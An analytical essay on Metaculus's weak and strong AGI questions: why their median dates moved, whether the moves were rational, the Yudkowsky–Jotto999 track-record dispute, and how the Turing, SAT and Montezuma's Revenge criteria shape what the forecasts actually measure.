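To an observer, this forecaster seems complacent for a year and a half and then seems to panic, although every step is sound. Greg Colbourn described much the same pattern when he guessed that the weak question's date moved further into the future during 2021 because GPT-4 had not appeared.

The size of a justified jump depends on how likely the news seemed beforehand. If the forecaster had given the breakthrough an 80 per cent chance instead of 29, they would have started at 48 per cent, and its arrival would have moved them only seven points. Kokotajlo would therefore have to argue that the news should have seemed likely. He thought something like Gato was likely because its parts were public. David Johnston, the forecaster who went from 2034 to 2026 after Gato, replied that he had doubted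 that anyone would want the combination, and published components are little evidence of that. Kokotajlo could still answer that DeepMind and OpenAI had been saying for years that they wanted general systems, so Johnston had doubted it too much. That dispute is about the laboratories' motives, and it isn't obvious in hindsight who was right.

Yudkowsky's position, taken literally, is harder to reconcile with the rule. Under it, relevant news should move anyone who was not certain it would come. To be unmoved by Gato, he must have been sure that something like it would appear about then, or have thought it had no bearing on his date for AGI. Bensinger's account suggests the latter. He wrote that Yudkowsky had made no prediction specific to Gato and that it was only the broad sort of thing his view allowed. In that case, his steadiness is little evidence about whether the weak question's forecasters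 should have moved, since their question required language and game playing in one system and his idea of AGI did not depend on that.

### Why the rule does not apply to a median date

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI arriving by the end of 2035. But Metaculus's headline number is a date, and a forecaster who follows the rule perfectly can still expect that date to move.

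Suppose someone thinks AGI will arrive either between 2025 and 2035, with every year equally likely, or between 2060 and 2080. They expect to learn within a year which range is right.

| Chance of the early world | Median now | If the early world is confirmed | If the late world is confirmed | Average of the later medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2065 | 2030 | 2070 | 2058 |
| 70% | 2032 | 2030 | 2070 | 2042 |

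The forecaster in the first row should expect the median to move about eight years earlier on average, and the forecaster in the second row should expect it to move about ten years later. Neither has made a mistake. In the first row, the chance of arrival by 2040 is 30 per cent. That figure has a 30 per cent chance of becoming 100 and a 70 per cent chance of becoming 0, so it averages 30, as the rule requires.

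A median date can also move because time passes. A forecaster who gives AGI a steady 5 per cent chance of arriving in each year always has a median about thirteen and a half years away, so the median date moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI. That forecaster can be 95 per cent sure that next year's change will be to a later date. Yudkowsky complained about a move to earlier dates, which the passage of time can't justify, but the example shows that a predictable drift in dates is not by itself irrational.

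Testing this view fairly requires converting the medians back into probabilities. Estimated from the April quartiles, the weak pool's probability of arrival by October 2042 rose from 50 to about 72 per cent. If the pool had given a spring like that one chance in four, it should have expected its probability to fall to about 43 per cent otherwise. Those expectations are reasonable, so the arithmetic alone does not show that the forecasters should have moved earlier.

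### The fifteen-year rise that came first

Another commenter, MondSemmel, made the charge of one-way drift most plainly, saying that the AI forecasts kept getting shorter, the predictable direction, instead of occasionally getting longer as they would in a random walk. In a random walk, each step is equally likely to go either way, and past steps don't help predict the next.

But the weak question's date had recently moved later for about a year. The median was 2032 in August 2020 and still 2032 that November. In February 2021, Alexander's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) put forecasters' expectations for AGI between 2035 and 2040, and by October the weak question was at 2047. In the autumn of 2021, someone who expected AGI late could have made the reverse of Yudkowsky's remark, saying that the crowd was slowly moving toward the sceptics' date, but the next large move went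 the other way.

This history rules out a steady drift toward earlier dates, at least on the weak question. It doesn't clear the pool, though, because a sound forecast can only swing about so much. When the expected changes cancel, the squares of all the changes, added up from now until the answer is known, come on average to

p(1 − p)

If the probability of an event is p today, it will be 1 with chance p and 0 otherwise when the question resolves. The square of the final probability therefore averages p, compared with p² today, and the difference, p − p², is the average sum of the squared changes along the way. A forecaster who starts at 50 per cent can expect the squared changes to add up to 0.25 over the life of the question.

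In August 2020 the weak pool gave a 50 per cent chance of arrival by 2032. If its curve in October 2021 had the same shape as in April 2022, only stretched over a longer period, that chance had dropped to roughly 25 per cent. By 20 April 2022 it was back at 50. The squares of these two changes sum to 0.125, half of the total expected over the question's lifetime, yet after twenty months the pool was as uncertain as when it started. One series can do this by luck, and the early pool was small. Still, the problem seems better described as swinging too much than as drifting one way.

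Over a few weeks, however, Yudkowsky's description does fit. About four of the eleven years of the April fall came after 12 April, when none of the month's three announcements was new. Anyone who knew that members return to the question slowly, and that their old forecasts lose weight as new ones come in, could have predicted on 12 April that the median would keep falling. In the same thread, a commenter called artifex wrote that the medians do change in ways that break the rules of good reasoning, because members' time is scarce. Only 601 members had more than 1,000 points, which artifex considered a basic amount of forecasting. This kind of lag can occur even if every member is rational, as long as they check the question only every few months.

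### What Jotto999 wanted from the critics

Jotto999 published the essay on 20 May, eight days after the second remark, and compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, declines to say when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. According to the essay, a track record requires forecasts that are registered in advance, clear enough for everyone to agree whether the event happened, expressed with probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had criticised people whose forecasts would eventually be scored, but had offered no distribution of his own to compare with theirs.

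He had given reasons for not doing so. He thought that naming particular years was harmful to thinking, feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and worried about what AGI dates do to people's mental health. He conceded, however, that his behaviour revealed a median "well before 2050". Jotto999 was unconvinced by these reasons, arguing that forecasters get better at stating probabilities with practice and that someone who never tests an intuition cannot learn whether it is any good. Jotto999 also doubted that a writer who regularly told readers they were doomed was protecting their mental health.

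Jotto999's essay urges Yudkowsky to open a Metaculus account and get feedback, but neither AGI question would have given him any for years. An account would have given him a dated forecast that other people could check later. Jotto999 answered that critics should at least show good calibration on three-year AI questions, since those who fail there are unlikely to do better over thirty years. This is a sensible filter, although Yudkowsky's defenders did not think that skill on narrow AI questions was strong evidence of skill at forecasting AGI.

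Yudkowsky replied that his remark of 18 April, which asked what the forecast would look like in three more years, had implied that it would move again. It did so within a month, and he called this a "successful advance prediction". Eli Tyre answered that Yudkowsky had missed the essay's main point. Tyre argued that if the median had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, or, more likely, everyone would have forgotten the remark.

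The reply from artifex went further and asked how hard the prediction had been. Artifex thought most Metaculus members would have expected a five-year fall at some point in three years. As an illustration, artifex gave an 80 per cent chance that the median on the "general AI question" would fall by five years within three years, and an 85 per cent chance that it would rise by five years in the same period. Both can happen because the median is volatile, and both did. According to artifex, the median was 28 June 2036 at one point in July 2022, 30 July 2043 in September, and 13 March 2038 when artifex checked again. Those dates match the strong question, so its median rose seven years in about two months and later fell by more than five.

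When an event has an 80 per cent chance on the ordinary view, someone who was certain of it gains at most a factor of 1.25 in credibility when it happens. Paul Christiano described a bet he and Yudkowsky had agreed on that would yield one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky if he won, doubling the odds in his favour, and an eighth of a bit against him if he lost. Two people who gave an event 16 and 8 per cent would produce almost exactly those amounts, so a modest bet on a clear event can provide more evidence than a correct hint about a volatile median.

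Bensinger made a fair point in Yudkowsky's defence. He argued that Yudkowsky had never claimed to beat Metaculus in general, only that it was wrong about one unusually hard question, and that this is an ordinary thing to believe. Yudkowsky had also made his "well before 2050" statement in December 2021, before the forecasts shifted. Bensinger thought it deserved only a small update in Yudkowsky's favour. That seems about right for the strong question, whose median was then in the 2050s, but the statement deserves almost no credit on the weak question, which had already stood at 2047 two months earlier.

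In a comment, Yudkowsky admitted he had understated his position compared with what "the reality" turned out to be. Jotto999 replied with a deeper objection, that a new Metaculus median is only another forecast. If the crowd moves toward a critic's date, it may have moved closer to the truth or it may now share the critic's error, and nobody can tell which until the question resolves. The essay's opponents seldom answered this, perhaps because most of them already believed the earlier date was right.

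Metaculus has since tried to make such comparisons easier. The notebook *A public prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (christian, 2022) is dated the day of his first remark. Metaculus' *Eliezer Yudkowsky* collects his public predictions and shows them beside community forecasts on linked questions.

### Did anyone forecast the second fall?

Metaculus already had something close to the forecast of a forecast that Yudkowsky asked for. Question 4815, the companion question on what top forecasters would expect on 1 July 2022, stayed open for eight days after he wrote his first remark.

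Question 4815 almost certainly tracked the weak AGI question, although its title refers only to "the first Artificial General Intelligence". It opened on 15 July 2020, five weeks before the strong question existed, and its wording echoes the weak question's title at the time. Metaculus resolved it as June 2030, which is closer to the weak question's median than to the strong question's. The weak question's median was March 2029 two days after the resolution date, while the strong question's was still in the second half of the 2030s (April 2038 in June, according to Transpolitica).

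Forecasters on question 4815 did not foresee the second fall. Their closing median, May 2035, was three years later than the weak question's date at the time, so if anything they expected caution or a rebound like the one after 2020. The page shows a 3.4 per cent chance of a date before 21 July 2023 and a 25 per cent chance of one before May 2031. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates gives about a 22 per cent chance of June 2030 or earlier, and a more natural curve would give slightly less.

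A well-calibrated forecaster gets a result that far out about one time in five. A pool that updates too slowly would get one perhaps half the time or more, so the outcome favours Yudkowsky's description by about two or three to one. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had recorded the top forecasters' own date in April. They may have moved five years, from 2035, or less than two, from 2032.

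Question 4815 also weakens the excuse that critics had nothing to gain by forecasting on the site, because it was due to resolve in ten weeks, unlike the AGI questions. Someone who was sure on 18 April that the crowd would keep moving earlier could have entered a curve centred on 2030 and had a score by July. With four times the pool's probability near June 2030, they would have beaten the pool by about 1.4 (ln 4) on the logarithmic score. This would have met the essay's demands for a registered, clear and numerical forecast, though a good score on one question could still be luck.

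Over the three years Yudkowsky had asked about, however, the median did move earlier, as he had implied. The weak question's median was 2033 when he wrote and 2 May 2027 in July 2025, about six years earlier. Nearly all of that change had happened by December 2022, when the median was 30 October 2027. It then moved earlier still, with Leong's headline of March 2023 putting weak AGI two years away, before moving later again. In late October 2025 it was 27 September 2027, nearly five months later than in July. A forecaster in April 2022 would have been right to expect the median to move about six years earlier over the next three years, but from December 2022 onward, knowing that the crowd had been slow would have given little idea of which way it would move next.

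## The view that the tests do not measure general AI

Ryan Carey doubted that the weak question's date was informative about general AI. If it isn't, it doesn't matter whether forecasters moved too far or too late. Commenting under Leong's post on 12 April 2022, he warned that one system could do all four of the question's nearly solved tasks without being able to automate all human work. Charles He, another commenter, said he did not know much about AI but thought the tests described something different from what many people would call AGI.

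Leong had already partly answered this in a footnote to his post. He argued that a forecasting site needs objective criteria, and that an AI that met these particular criteria would surely have immense implications.

The first half of that argument is sound, because without a list of tests, somebody has to judge whether a vague term applies. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. That question is easy to resolve, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as progress in AI.

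### What a pass would show

The second half of Leong's answer depends on how a system passes. If the easiest way to pass the four tests is to build a system with broad abilities, a pass is strong evidence of those abilities. It is much weaker evidence if a laboratory aims at the tests. Developers can train a network on thousands of mathematics problems, have it copy recordings of expert play, and give it instructions for sounding like a person. The unified-system clause rules out a bundle of separate programs, but it allows a single network prepared for exactly these four tasks.

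Critics on the EA Forum later added that all the tasks in both questions are short, so an AI could pass them and still be unable to replace most office workers because it could not sustain a long piece of work. One forum user thought that without the Montezuma's Revenge test, the question would be far from describing AGI. There is a good case for this view, since the game is the only one of the four tests that limits practice time and so measures how quickly a system learns something new.

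Some people have the same doubt about the strong question. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a play-money market that pays out if the strong question resolves on a system that the market's creator thinks it would be absurd to call AGI. The creator's rough standard is whether anything fundamental stops the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war. The market stood at 76 per cent, but it is so small that the figure reflects little more than a few people's opinions.

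### How far the definition moves the date

The tournament's forecasters answered questions about AI under several definitions, so their answers show how forecasts change with the wording when the people stay roughly the same. As Hadshar describes it, their "advanced AI" question had three tests like the strong question's (a two-hour adversarial Turing test, questions across many fields, and APPS programming problems) and took Montezuma's Revenge from the weak one, but it had no model car test. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90 per cent range of 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2097.

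In a survey after the tournament, many of the same people estimated the probability that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labour entirely, or would change the world about as much. They also estimated the probability that world output would have grown by more than 15 per cent in a single year by then. The table compares all four definitions on the same basis. The first two rows are estimates that assume the forecasters spread their probability evenly between the dates for which they gave figures.

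| Event by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes the "advanced AI" tests | about 57% | about 71% |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | about 42% | about 61% |
| Cheap AI can replace human labour, or has a comparable effect | 13% | 25% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% | 16% |

Both superforecasters and experts thought it more likely than not that a system would pass the "advanced AI" tests by 2070, but unlikely that AI would be able to replace human labour by then. Each group's probability for replacing human labour was about 45 percentage points lower than its probability for passing the tests. On the same definition, experts' probabilities were 12 to 19 points higher than superforecasters'. The wording therefore mattered about three times as much as the group in this comparison, which supports Carey.

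But some of the gap may come from how the survey was run. It offered no prizes for accuracy and involved no discussion, and the answers don't fit together well. The superforecasters put the chance of 15 per cent growth at 3.8 per cent by 2070 but 3 per cent by 2100, although it cannot be less likely by the later date. About 26 per cent of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38 per cent agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

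Who was forecasting mattered more in the gap between the tournament and Metaculus. When the tournament ended, the two Metaculus medians were 2028 and 2040, so a change of tests moved the date by 12 years among people on the same site. Hadshar's ranking of the tests by difficulty implies that Metaculus members would have dated the tournament's tests somewhere between the two. If so, the superforecasters' date was 20 to 32 years later than theirs for reasons other than wording, and the experts' was 6 to 18 years later. The ranking isn't strict, though, because a system could pass all the strong question's tests and still fail the tournament's if it had never learned an Atari game.

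Samotsvety (2023) shows how far forecasts can differ under one definition of AGI. In January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, estimated when a system would be able to pass an adversarial Turing test against someone who knows more than 95 per cent of the population and can consult experts. The group asked them to apply this definition "in spirit", so that a powerful system would still count even if judges could spot it by some quirk. Their dates for a 50 per cent chance of AGI ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041.

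That is a spread of 26 years among people who had discussed the subject together, more than twice the gap between the two Metaculus questions. The group's average estimate of the chance of AGI by late 2042 also rose quickly, from 32 per cent in an earlier round with largely the same members to about 50 per cent by January. Samotsvety attributed the change to more time to think and more experience with the latest systems.

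Wording could easily account for a difference of ten years or more between two forecasts, but estimating its effect from the medians requires knowing who answered and when. Superforecasters whose question used a list of tests gave a date almost twenty years later than Samotsvety, whose question used a hard Turing test.

### Did forecasters go by the text?

Carey's warning applied most strongly to readers who saw the headline date and never opened the question. It also applied to the forecasters, and some later evidence suggests that many of them gave the tests little attention.

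Metaculus lets members propose and vote on "key factors" that might move a forecast. On 30 October 2025, it listed five for the weak question. The most popular, with 27 votes, was a Chinese war over Taiwan. The second, with 22, was an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, presumably a joke. The rest concerned long chains of actions by AI agents, delays to power supplies and chip exports, and contracts for computing capacity. None mentioned a Turing test, an exam or a video game. The factors drew a few dozen votes on a question with 1,700 forecasters, so the votes reflect the discussion more than the views of all the forecasters.

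The forecast dates are better evidence. A separate question asks how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Its median on the same day in October 2025 was 32.8 months. Adding that to the weak question's median of 17 October 2027 puts superintelligence in about July 2030. The strong question's median was June 2033, so Metaculus forecasters as a group seemed to expect superintelligence almost three years before the first "general AI system".

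The order could be an artifact, because medians of different quantities don't add up exactly and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question. It could also be deliberate, since someone might expect an AI to outthink everyone long before it has a robot body that can assemble a model car. Even so, the two results fit together only if "general AI" means passing the strong question's particular tests and "superintelligent" means something much looser. In October 2026, Metaculus still showed this order, although the gap had shrunk to about ten months.

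### Sentences and exam papers

Of the weak question's tests, WinoGrande has the oldest claims of success, though these were for specialised programs. *WinoWhat* reports a GPT-4 score 2.5 points below the one the question requires. The gap matters for settling the question, but it is very little evidence of how well GPT-4 understands ordinary sentences.

The best-known claim about SAT mathematics came in March 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800. OpenAI put this at the 89th percentile, above the required 75th. However, the criteria require a system to work from images of the exam pages alone, and OpenAI supplied images only for the questions that needed them. The criteria also require the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders could not check because OpenAI published no details of the data. Forum commenters think current leading models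 were very probably trained on more than ten, and that laboratories are reluctant to reveal what they train on.

Making a model stronger does not help it satisfy the clause on training data. A laboratory could train a special model on filtered data, but its only reason to do so would be to settle the Metaculus question. The question's judges could also decide that the clause no longer matters, since a system that can solve new problems doesn't need to have memorised old ones.

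### What counts as a Turing test

The most publicised claim is that large language models have passed the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then choose which was human. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, got 56 per cent. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, got 23 per cent, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 21 per cent.

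The models' results depended heavily on the persona instructions. Without them, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent and LLaMa-3.1 to 38, according to *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the research. Nearly 500 undergraduates and paid online participants took part, and a separate replication allowed 15 minutes. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version published in May 2026, limits the claim to short interactions.

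Forecasters on the weak question had to decide whether results like these meet a test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". Metaculus's administrators had looked at transcripts from past Loebner contests and found that judges asked the programs Winograd schema questions. They ruled that the criteria call for an adversarial test by "reasonably well informed judges", as opposed to judges with little or no knowledge of the field. Undergraduates and paid volunteers would have difficulty meeting that standard, so the study does not settle this part of the question, even though it is a fair test of the kind Alan Turing proposed.

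*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs the contest's format. In the finals, four judges each questioned one program and one person in every round, over four rounds of 25 minutes, and a program needed to fool half the judges to win silver. If each judge independently picks the program as the human with probability p, the chance that at least two of the four do so is

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³

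The table applies this to the rates at which Jones and Bergen's participants chose each system, as if they had been the judges.

| System | Chosen as the human | Chance of fooling two or more of four judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 94% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 77% |
| A perfect imitation of a person | 50% | 69% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 45% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 23% |
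| GPT-4o | 21% | 20% |

With these judges, ELIZA would take silver in almost one contest in four, and a perfect imitation of a person would miss it in almost one in three. A single win would therefore mean little, which gives some weight to the word "reliably" in the criteria. To win nine contests in ten, a program would need each judge to pick it over the real person about 68 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 managed 73 per cent in five-minute chats with lay judges, but how far that would fall with informed judges and 25 minutes is unknown. The UC San Diego students did slightly better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus life.

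*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that a language model would find it harder to pass as human in Finland, where judges could draw on the local language and culture. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model met the preregistered criterion, but with so few games, the results are also consistent with judges who are right about twice as often as they are wrong.

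Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and found that only one participant mistook the model for the person. They called it premature to claim that a model had passed the test. But their model was from the GPT-4 family, and GPT-4o also did badly in Jones and Bergen's test, so the result is weak evidence about later systems. It does show that people can still tell a fluent model from a person in a stricter test.

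Bergen said of the persona result that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is, not how intelligent. The creator of Mitsuku, which won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, had made a similar point. If a judge asks for the population of Norway, a program that gives the exact figure looks less human than one that says it doesn't know.

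A more capable system can therefore do worse unless someone tells it to hide what it knows. An ordinary chatbot's rules would also give it away. One commenter on the strong question noted that a judge could simply ask how to make a chemical weapon, and the chatbot would respond with a lecture. This could still work after AGI arrives, because the questions require someone to actually build a system that passes, not just be able to.

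People who accept the study's result disagree about its relevance. A commenter under the EA Forum post *Large language models pass the Turing test* conceded that AI had passed Turing's version, but thought the stricter form on Metaculus was still the useful one for deciding when AGI has arrived. The commenter noted that models still struggled with business tasks that an average person could do well within five minutes. Another forum user had bet that existing models, with less than $100,000 of further training, would match the median person on a Loebner-type test. This user thought Metaculus's judges might agree, partly because the administrators' ruling was old.

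Metaculus has had trouble resolving questions about simpler versions of the Turing test. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "ambiguous", presumably because nobody runs the contest any more. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed by December 2024 with 791 forecasters and a community forecast of 60 per cent, but had not yet been resolved. Forecasters expected the hardest version, in which the judges are experts, to be passed later. In October 2025, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of 10 May 2029, about nineteen months later than the weak question's.

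### The last test and the single system

The obstacle in the Montezuma's Revenge test is the 100-hour limit rather than the judges. Even a version of Go-Explore fast enough to meet that limit would not resolve the question, because it could not talk, solve exam problems or explain what it is doing.

Because a single system must pass all the tests, meeting the criteria depends as much on a laboratory's motive as on its ability. A laboratory would have to take a model that converses and does mathematics, teach it an old video game under a strict time limit, and announce the result. In 2022 a laboratory had put games and language in one network with Gato, but that did not give laboratories a reason to attempt this particular combination.

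At least one trader bet on this difficulty. The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* followed the weak question, and one participant bet against it when it stood at 29 per cent, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system requirement. Another refused to bet because the market would resolve on whether "industry experts" agreed, and this person considered such experts biased. This participant would have preferred the sort of fixed criteria that Carey had criticised.

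### Why the date moved later while the question stayed open

The weak question's median was 18 October 2025 when the Manifold market opened, and January 2026 in The Decoder's 2023 article. Both dates passed without the question resolving. The table shows later medians for the weak and strong questions, with quartiles in brackets.

| Reading | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
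| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The March figure comes from Longterm Wiki and the others from Metaculus. Between 31 August 2025 and 20 June 2026, the weak question's median on Metaculus moved fourteen months later. The passage of time alone would have moved it further than that, so the shift is not evidence that forecasters had become less hopeful about AI.

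The August forecast put about a third of its probability before 20 June 2026. If forecasters had ruled out each date that passed without an announcement and otherwise kept their opinions, the median on 20 June 2026 would have been in the spring of 2029. The actual median that day was 23 June 2028, most of a year earlier. Either forecasters had become more optimistic even as the headline date moved later, or some had not updated their forecasts to rule out the dates that had passed.

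So much time could pass in this way because of what the tests required. According to the published results, no single system had met all the remaining conditions. The Turing test needed informed judges, the SAT test needed a developer who could vouch for the training data, and the game test allowed only about half the practice time that Go-Explore had needed. General progress in AI could make each condition easier to meet without anyone doing the work to meet it or announcing that they had.

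The medians reversed direction again between June and October 2026, moving almost ten months earlier on the weak question and more than two years earlier on the strong one. In October Metaculus still listed both questions as open, with about 1,800 forecasters on the weak one and 1,900 on the strong one.

The weak question's lower quartile in that reading was 23 September 2026, so a quarter of the pool's probability was on dates that had already passed. Members who believed that an existing system already met the four tests could reasonably forecast a past date, because Metaculus would backdate a late ruling to the system's first public description. Some of that probability may instead have come from members who had not looked at the question for a while. The pooled forecast doesn't show how much came from each group.

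### How a date and an ability can part

Suppose a forecaster expects a system to satisfy informed judges in 2029 and to pass the other three tests in 2027. If Metaculus's administrators accepted lay judges instead, the forecaster's date would move two years earlier without any system having improved. Now suppose the forecaster expects a system to pass the three language tests in 2027 but thinks nobody will attempt Montezuma's Revenge until 2032. If a laboratory assigned a few engineers to the game in 2028, the date would move four years earlier because of the laboratory's priorities. The question could also stay open for years after a system can do most office work, because no laboratory has run the video game test.

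In April 2022, forecasters who worked from the criteria were judging when a single system would pass four tests and whether anyone would be willing to announce it. Those who went by the title may have been forecasting general AI, but Metaculus will score them on the criteria. They could be right about AI in 2032 and still lose points if a laboratory with a very capable model never trains it to play the game used in one of the tests.
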